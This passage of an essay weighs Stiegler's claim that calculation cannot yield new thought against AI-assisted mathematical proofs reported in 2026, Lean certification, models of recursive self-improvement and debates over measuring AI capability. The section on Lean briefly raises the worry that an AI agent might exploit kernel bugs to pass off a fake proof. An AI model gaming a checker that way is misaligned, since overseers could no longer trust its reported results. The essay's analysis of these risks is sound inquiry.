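The central idea goes back to an easier version of the problem, in which mathematicians count the solutions of an equation in a finite system of numbers, such as the remainders after division by 7. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to bound the count. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over, as (x − 2)³ is at 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros if each counts as often as it repeats. If there are N solutions and the polynomial is zero m times over at each, then

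N ≤ d/m

If a polynomial of degree 120 is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 12 solutions. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the bound sharp. Mathematicians establish the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, which they can't do with a whole number, so the argument had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries, and number theorists have used single lifts for decades. The proof uses a long chain of lifts, each taking the place of one more repetition. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

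He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Part of the inspiration came from an argument that OpenAI had included among its own AI results, in which he recognized Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. By his account, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogy, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. He says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages.

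The most famous result of the year is therefore a weak counterexample to step 5, which denies only that calculation can produce new thought by itself. According to Quanta's column, the proof seems to have needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Those results are less famous but a fairer test of what a model does on its own.

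The date of the proof was a surprise, but its conclusion was not, since mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that they had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Williams reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. An event with a 10% chance has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, a little more than three heads in a row, so it is hardly beyond all calculation. Some people already expected the proof by then. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls telling a dinner companion the night before not to be sure that it would take years,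 because AI had already proved a weaker form.

The proof's approach was far less predictable than its date, and experts can't yet say how new it is. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three results announced that day. At first look, the proof draws on a great deal of existing number theory. Williams writes that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

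### Quantum queries and permanents

Specialists at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

The conjecture concerns how many entries of a long list of bits an algorithm has to read. If a quantum computer reads the list T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the next influential one, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. So for yes-or-no questions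 on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot reduce the number of reads exponentially compared with an ordinary one. In his post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson says that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. The proof passes the certification test more fully than the Riemann proof does, though Aaronson and Ambainis had already predicted the answer.

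In December, Quanta's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026) covered another old question. The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid both have n! terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant in about n³ steps. The conjecture, now proved, implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and again nearly everyone had expected the answer.

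### What Lean certifies

A proof in Lean is code. A small program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted.

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified his proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the steps. Comparing the statements matters because a dishonest person could write a library that defines the zeta function as something with no zeros, and then prove the hypothesis in one line.

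The kernel can also have bugs, and Aaronson mentions past ones that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and volunteers ran it on Alpöge's code. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had to be retracted, though several without one had failed.

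None of this refutes Stiegler's claim that people can never delegate synthetic certification, the acceptance of a new category. Lean does analytic certification, which he accepted that machines can do. Number theorists still had to do a small synthetic part, agreeing that a formula in Mathlib means what Riemann meant.

Lean also does not certify the explanation that comes with a theorem. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids, does not match the written proof. For the exotic sphere, Lean has checked only the monopole route. Morrison joked that the lasagna proof might therefore be nonsense, and invited people to use their AIs to help write the missing code in a repository.

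Stiegler might have found the joke alarming. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Ordinary peer review looks slow beside machine checking. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but people using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Mathematicians now accept a theorem that hardly any of them could explain, so analytic certification is well ahead of understanding.

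### Implied and known

Stiegler could not argue, as a sceptic might, that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only uncovered what already followed from the axioms of mathematics, without giving up mathematics as an example of noesis. By that argument no theorem is ever new, including those that people prove.

Information can also imply facts that nobody knows. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, which a patient reader could find by hand. The product of two 300-digit primes also determines its factors, but nobody can find them. By Shannon's measure, the uncertainty about the factors given the product is zero bits in both cases, because the measure doesn't include the work needed to find them.

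Marc Finzi and colleagues tried to take account of that work in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026). They consider an observer with limited computing time. Of all the programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of some data:

total = length of the program + bits needed for what it fails to predict

The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer. A long run of digits from a hidden random-number generator has almost no epiplexity for someone who can't work out the generator in time. The Game of Life, by contrast, has only two short rules, but someone without the time to compute every step will predict the grid better by learning how gliders move, and a description that includes gliders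 is longer than the rules. So a deterministic calculation can create structure for a limited observer to learn, even though one with unlimited time would find nothing new in it.

All real observers are limited, including mathematicians. This answers the sceptic, but it does not show that the structure is worth learning, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its importance. An enormous table of chess endgames could contain plenty of structure without giving anyone a new way to think about chess.

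### Asking and answering

People chose all of these questions, some of them long before computers existed.

| Question settled in 2026 | Who first asked it |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Henri Poincaré, 1904, in an earlier form |
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 |
| VP versus VNP | Leslie Valiant, 1979 |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 |

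But the fact that someone else asked the questions can't disqualify the answers, or it would disqualify many human ones as well. The mathematician Emily Riehl gives the example of Maryna Viazovska, who showed in 2016 how to pack spheres as tightly as possible in eight dimensions. Nobody thinks less of her proof because other people had already asked the question.

Machines also pose questions. Quanta's April article describes programs that formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with very little human help. Any program can produce millions of conjectures, but it is harder to find one that deserves a decade of people's attention, and no checker can quickly judge whether a conjecture does.

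In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison seems wrong in one respect, because chess has a fixed goal while mathematicians keep adding to the list of things they want to know. Riehl recalls Gowers's distinction between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and those who mainly want to build and understand theories. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a quotation from the topologist William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

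Riemann's own paper shows the difference between inventing a category and answering a question within one. Leonhard Euler had studied an infinite sum connected with the primes. Riemann let its variable take complex values and tied the distribution of the primes to the places where the resulting function is zero. This was a clear case of categorial invention, and number theorists have thought in those terms ever since. The hypothesis came up along the way, and Riemann wrote that he had made a few vain attempts to prove it and put it aside because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. The 2026 proof answers a question that only makes sense within the categories he introduced. Similarly, the new four-dimensional spheres belong to a category that Milnor opened in 1956.

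None of the 2026 results has clearly passed the test of new categories, but it may be too early to tell. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his ideas about groups became a standard tool only after Camille Jordan's textbook of 1870. The chain of theta lifts is a plausible candidate, because it gives mathematicians something to use where they would like to differentiate a whole number. If they find that it works on other problems and start to teach it, a concept that came partly from Claude will have changed the field. They would first have to extract it from the written version Alpöge generated, which runs to more than 250,000 pages and includes obvious statements, such as that a number other than one half is either larger or smaller than one half. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

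They may also lose the motive to look for others. In a post five days before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated answer could contaminate that problem "as a source of further advances". He argued that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, so most of the problem's value lay in the mathematics people might develop while working on it. In the nineteenth century, for instance, Ernst Kummer used his "ideal numbers" to prove many cases of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they went on to reshape algebra. If Kummer had received a correct proof in 17 million lines, he might have worked on something else.

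### Work without a checker

Models have so far succeeded mostly in fields where a program can check the answer, and have done less well where a person has to judge it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

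The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may explain much of the other findings. A system gains little from many attempts if it can't identify the best one, and a checker that favors the model's usual style will reject unusual answers first. This is a measurable form of Stiegler's worry about the probable, but it concerns the quality of the checker, which developers can improve.

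Biology lies in between, because a laboratory can test an idea, but slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

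If Mestre is right about the overlap, the system was no surprise to at least one group of specialists, even if the agents found it independently. Two teams often make the same discovery without either copying the other. But people can judge a proof without knowing where it came from, whereas whether a discovery was surprising depends on who knew what beforehand, which Lean cannot check. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

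## Does the argument rule out exponential growth of machine intelligence?

A model that helps to build a better model may do more than one that settles a conjecture, because its successor can help to build the next one. Since the 1960s several writers have argued that such a loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement, would make machine intelligence grow exponentially or faster. Step 5 of Stiegler's argument is that scaling up calculation does not yield noesis. Calculation could still grow enormously without turning into noesis, so whether step 5 rules out exponential growth depends largely on whether the loop needs noesis to keep going.

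### From Good to the present

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway growth in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

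If noesis is an intellectual activity, Stiegler has to deny that Good's machine could exist. But a machine that was hopeless at poetry and politics, and so didn't meet Good's definition, could still start the loop if it designed machines better than people do.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By "singularity" he meant a point beyond which our present ways of picturing the future stop working. This is close to Stiegler's bifurcation, a turn that nobody could have calculated. Vinge also thought people might reach the singularity by working ever more closely with computers. Step 5 does not exclude this route, since Stiegler allowed that a person with a computer can think something new.

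The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to the view that Stiegler attacked. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he extrapolated the growth of computing power per dollar and argued that the rate of exponential growth was itself rising. He expected the twenty-first century to see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the system supplies most of the effort itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.

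Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) models progress in software alone. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has taken over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They then estimate, with much guesswork, how much research would speed up at that point, how much further research would improve software, and how far software is from its limits. They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

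### What the exponent stands for

A single equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = a·I^k

I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and a sets the pace. The exponent k determines how strongly the present level speeds up further gains. In AI research it combines two effects, which economists who study innovation often write like this:

(dI/dt)/I = a·R^λ / I^β

R is research effort. If doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, λ is 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress never gets harder, β is 0. If β is 1, each doubling of I halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. Now let AI do all the research, so that R equals I. Multiplying both sides by I gives

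k = 1 + λ − β

The table starts each case at I = 1 with a = 0.5.

| λ | β | k | I at time 1 | I at time 1.9 | I at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20 | unbounded |

Growth is exponential only when k is exactly 1, meaning that the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. If k is below 1, growth continues, but more slowly than exponentially. If k is above 1, the equation makes I infinite at a finite time, which is physically impossible, so the equation must fail before then.

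Computer chips give some idea of realistic values. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. But density still doubled about 20 times over those decades, while research effort doubled only about four times, so λ was roughly five times β. If chips had been able to do that research themselves, k would have been above 1.

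AI research may be less favourable, because it needs experiments on expensive hardware as well as ideas. Suppose effort is the square root of the product of ideas and experiments, and the number of experiments is fixed. Then λ is effectively halved. With λ = 1 and β = 0.75, k falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and growth becomes slower than exponential instead of explosive.

Nothing in these equations stands for noesis. I only has to measure how well a system does AI research.

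### Kelly's disc

In the passages Stiegler quotes, Kevin Kelly criticizes Bostrom for plotting intelligence on a single scale that rises from small animals to geniuses. Kelly prefers a disc with every living species at its edge, since all have survived equally long. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a calculator excels only at arithmetic.

Stiegler complains that Kelly "completely ignores" exosomatization, the making of organs outside the body. Kelly mentions that people learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method unknown in biology, and Stiegler replies that Kelly is describing exosomatization without recognizing it. Exosomatization matters to Stiegler because he thinks only an intelligence that depends on artefacts can become stupid. An animal may die when its intelligence fails, but people can build tools that make them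 worse at thinking.

Neither point weakens Good's loop much. AI research can be one ability among thousands, and a system that got better at it could speed up the work even if it lacked other abilities, such as remembering where acorns are. One of Stiegler's own examples involves growth in a single quantity, speed. He compares arrows that fly at 350 kilometres per hour with rockets that reach 28,000, which is 80 times as fast. Arrows and rockets didn't need to have anything else in common for that growth to occur.

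Kelly's point is a stronger objection to the word "exponential". If intelligence has no natural unit, someone could plot its logarithm instead, and exponential growth would become a straight line. Chess ratings work a bit like this, since each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. So a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially means little without a specified scale. Switching to a logarithm does not remove an explosion, however, since when k is 2, the logarithm of I also becomes infinite at time 2.

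Stiegler also says that "the faculties are social, and not just psychic". He regards the modes of thinking that Kelly lists, such as deduction and long-term memory, as only functions, whereas a faculty such as judgement also exists in universities and in the disputes between their departments. On this view, an isolated AI model would lack the social side of judgement that a research community has.

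This seems right about research, but it bears more on what is growing than on whether it can grow. The thing that improves AI models today is a company, with staff, chips, code, money and a large number of AI agents. Stiegler called such groups "complex exorganisms" and thought they were liable to become massively anthropic and collapse. Collapse would end the growth, but for reasons that have little to do with calculation, and it could come after the company had built something very powerful.

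### A law that industry makes true

In his 2019 lectures in Nanjing, Stiegler took up Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965. Stiegler follows the philosopher Sacha Loève, who quotes Moore as saying that the law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers know they must keep up with the predicted rate to remain competitive, so they work to meet it.

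Stiegler therefore calls Moore's law a "pseudo-law". It may be true in fact, but no theory explains why it should be. He compares it to what the philosopher John Austin called performative utterances, such as "I promise", which bring about what they describe.

The figures from Bloom and his colleagues fit this well, since the industry kept the trend going by hiring many more researchers. But declaring that a trend will continue does not make it technically possible. Around 2004, the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly, at roughly 4 billion cycles per second, because faster chips ran too hot, even though chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to keep raising them. Kurzweil also traced the improvement in computing per dollar back to the mechanical tabulators of around 1900, long before chipmakers had a trend to follow.

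Stiegler gives the doubling time as eighteen months, but Moore settled on two years in 1975. Over ten years, the number of components grows about 100-fold at Stiegler's rate and 32-fold at Moore's.

The point is a good objection to Kurzweil, who presented accelerating returns as something like a law of evolution. A trend that depends on investors can stop when they lose interest. Good and Bostrom don't need a law, only enough people who keep trying. If people do keep trying, a self-fulfilling prophecy of growth produces real growth, because chips made to satisfy a forecast calculate as fast as any others.

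The objection also gives some reason for hope. If companies produce the curve by acting on the expectation that it will continue, they could agree to change it, which they couldn't do with a law of nature.

### Transhumanism and entropy

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and many look forward to Vinge's singularity. In his 2016 lectures, Stiegler called transhumanism an ideology and "a new kind of marketing". He mentioned that it had its own university (Singularity University in California, which Kurzweil co-founded). He thought transhumanism aimed to make the market the only judge of which artificial organs people should develop. By 2019 he was calling it the global marketing strategy of the platforms.

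Advertising does not make a product fake, so the advertising of machine intelligence cannot show that its growth will stop. Stiegler objects to who decides what the growth is for. For example, a company might build a system that is superhuman at keeping people watching videos. The equation for growth would include that improvement but have no term for whether anyone was better off.

Stiegler criticizes Marx, Engels and Heidegger for failing to take entropy into account, and his general view suggests the same criticism of people who expect endless growth. That criticism would be unfair to Kurzweil, who discussed entropy in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued that evolution can build up order because it draws on a larger, disorderly system around it.

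Thermodynamics does set limits, and one can estimate some of them. If a one-gigawatt data centre doubled its power use every year, after 28 years it would need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. That kind of exponential growth has to end within a generation. But software can improve without using more power, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so energy limits don't rule out superhuman AI. Such limits would also apply to computers because they are physical objects, whether or not they think.

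### Is AI research speeding up?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

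A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. When progress gets harder, a laboratory needs more help just to keep its old pace, as the chipmakers did. If the index stays steady, AI might be contributing a lot or almost nothing, and outsiders can't tell which from the index alone. To find out, DeepMind would have to estimate what its researchers could have done without the tools.

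Other researchers have tested one part of the loop directly. An AI researcher can usually think of more experiments than the available chips can run, so choosing them well saves computing power. *TastyBench* calls this skill "research taste" and describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency. One part it lists is tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain", which includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results.

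Jaffe and Sherburn measured something similar in *TasteVal* (October 2026). Models and human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, which separated judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Three such doublings would multiply it by eight, so the best model in December 2025 was probably well behind those experts.

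This is direct evidence against the idea that choosing experiments needs something calculation cannot supply. If models can learn as much from half as many experiments, a fixed stock of chips also limits research less than it did.

Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it seems to be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked whether the models preferred the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers did. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people with relevant experience. With only 92 pairs, tossing a coin would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

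So a year of fast progress elsewhere did not obviously carry over to this task. But Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not whether a proposal led to anything. If one proposal contained an idea so unusual that most experts disliked it, and the idea later turned out to be right, a model that picked it would have lost a point. By Stiegler's standard, a perfect score could be a bad sign, because it would show that the model can reproduce a field's established taste.

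The two tests also differ in feedback, which may matter more. In *TasteVal*, whoever chose an experiment can learn from its result and choose again, while the judges of untested proposals in *TASTE* get no such feedback.

Outside AI research, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. A scientist who did 45 hours of work in 38 hours would be about 1.18 times as productive. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

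If AI did 90% of the work on a project instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before, the project would go ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI could make it go faster. But testing is slow for ordinary reasons. To learn whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, doctors have to wait five years, however brilliant they are.

### Measuring capability by prediction

Those who want to slow the loop need a way to measure I. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls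 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the model's cross-entropy in bits. A model with a cross-entropy of 3 bits per word has a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words. A model with a cross-entropy of 2 bits per word has a perplexity of 4. Cross-entropy also measures how well a model can compress text. A program could store 1,000 words in about 375 bytes using the first model and about 250 using the second.

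According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These small differences add up over a text. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the last model assigns an average 1,000-token stretch of the test data a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as GPT-4 does.

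The curve has also become much steeper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models tested on text from the company's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This contrasts with DeepMind's steady index, though the two companies measured different things. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape may be an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

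Comparing different companies' models is even harder, partly because the companies split text differently. If a program splits the average word into 1.5 tokens, 3 bits per word becomes 2 bits per token, so a perplexity of 8 per word becomes 4 per token with no change in the model.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on it would push companies to put more work into reinforcement learning.

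OpenAI's history supports the first of these objections. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The progress in between came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, showed very little of that progress.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models that predict equally well, scores on a general capability index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on how well models predict could at most halve the speed of progress.

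Stiegler would have disliked this measure for a more basic reason. It defines capability as success at prediction, and he believed prediction was opposed to thought. The words that first express a new idea are likely to be among those a model predicts worst, so the measure counts the part of the text that interested Stiegler most as error.

Prediction can still be difficult. To predict what comes after "8,633 =" in a table of prime factors, a model has to recall or calculate the factors 89 and 97. A model that predicted mathematicians' proofs very well would need a lot of mathematical skill. Such skill is enough for the growth accounts, which are about what systems can do.

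Researchers could use perplexity to test Stiegler's claim. They could train a model only on texts from before 1859, then compare its perplexity on Riemann's paper of that year with its perplexity on routine papers on the same subject. If the model assigned Riemann's step a fairly high probability, the step was less incalculable than Stiegler would have supposed. High perplexity would be harder to interpret, since a better model might have assigned the step a higher probability. There may also be too few old texts to train a good model, and OpenAI's test on its own code is not evidence either way.

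### Which step would have to be incalculable?

Suppose Stiegler is right that some step in AI research needs noesis and that only people can take it. Once machines do all the other work quickly, research effort stays at the level people can sustain. In the equation, R stops growing with I, so λ drops out and k becomes 1 − β. If progress does not get harder, k is 1 and growth is still exponential. If people had one indispensable idea a year and each idea doubled what the machines could do, capability would rise about a thousandfold in ten years.

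A human bottleneck this strict would therefore rule out Good's explosion, in which the time between improvements keeps shrinking. To rule out exponential growth as well, Stiegler would need β to be above zero. Judging by the chip industry, it probably is, but that is an empirical fact about how hard it is to keep improving things, which his argument about calculation doesn't establish. The bottleneck could also widen if more people joined in or worked faster with better tools.

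Most of the bottlenecks that researchers now report do not support Stiegler's argument. Chips are scarce because factories take years to build, and trials are slow because biological and physical processes take time. Models used to choose experiments badly, but in *TasteVal* they now choose them better than the experts did.

The best candidate is the decision about what should count as an improvement when the existing measures give no guidance. A recent example from AI research is the turn to reasoning models. Perplexity, the measure that had guided the field for years, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and people at several companies had to decide that a different kind of training was worth pursuing. They had partial evidence from benchmarks in mathematics and programming, but nobody could have reached that decision just by minimizing perplexity.

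If every major advance needed a decision like that, and no program could make one, Stiegler's argument would imply a limit on how fast machine intelligence can grow. Present models' poor scores on *TASTE* are some evidence that they are bad at such decisions, although *TASTE* measures agreement with experts about safety proposals, which is a rather different skill. A laboratory can also make a lot of progress between such decisions. After people decided to train models to reason, the models improved for years through ordinary calculation, and some of them now help choose the experiments.
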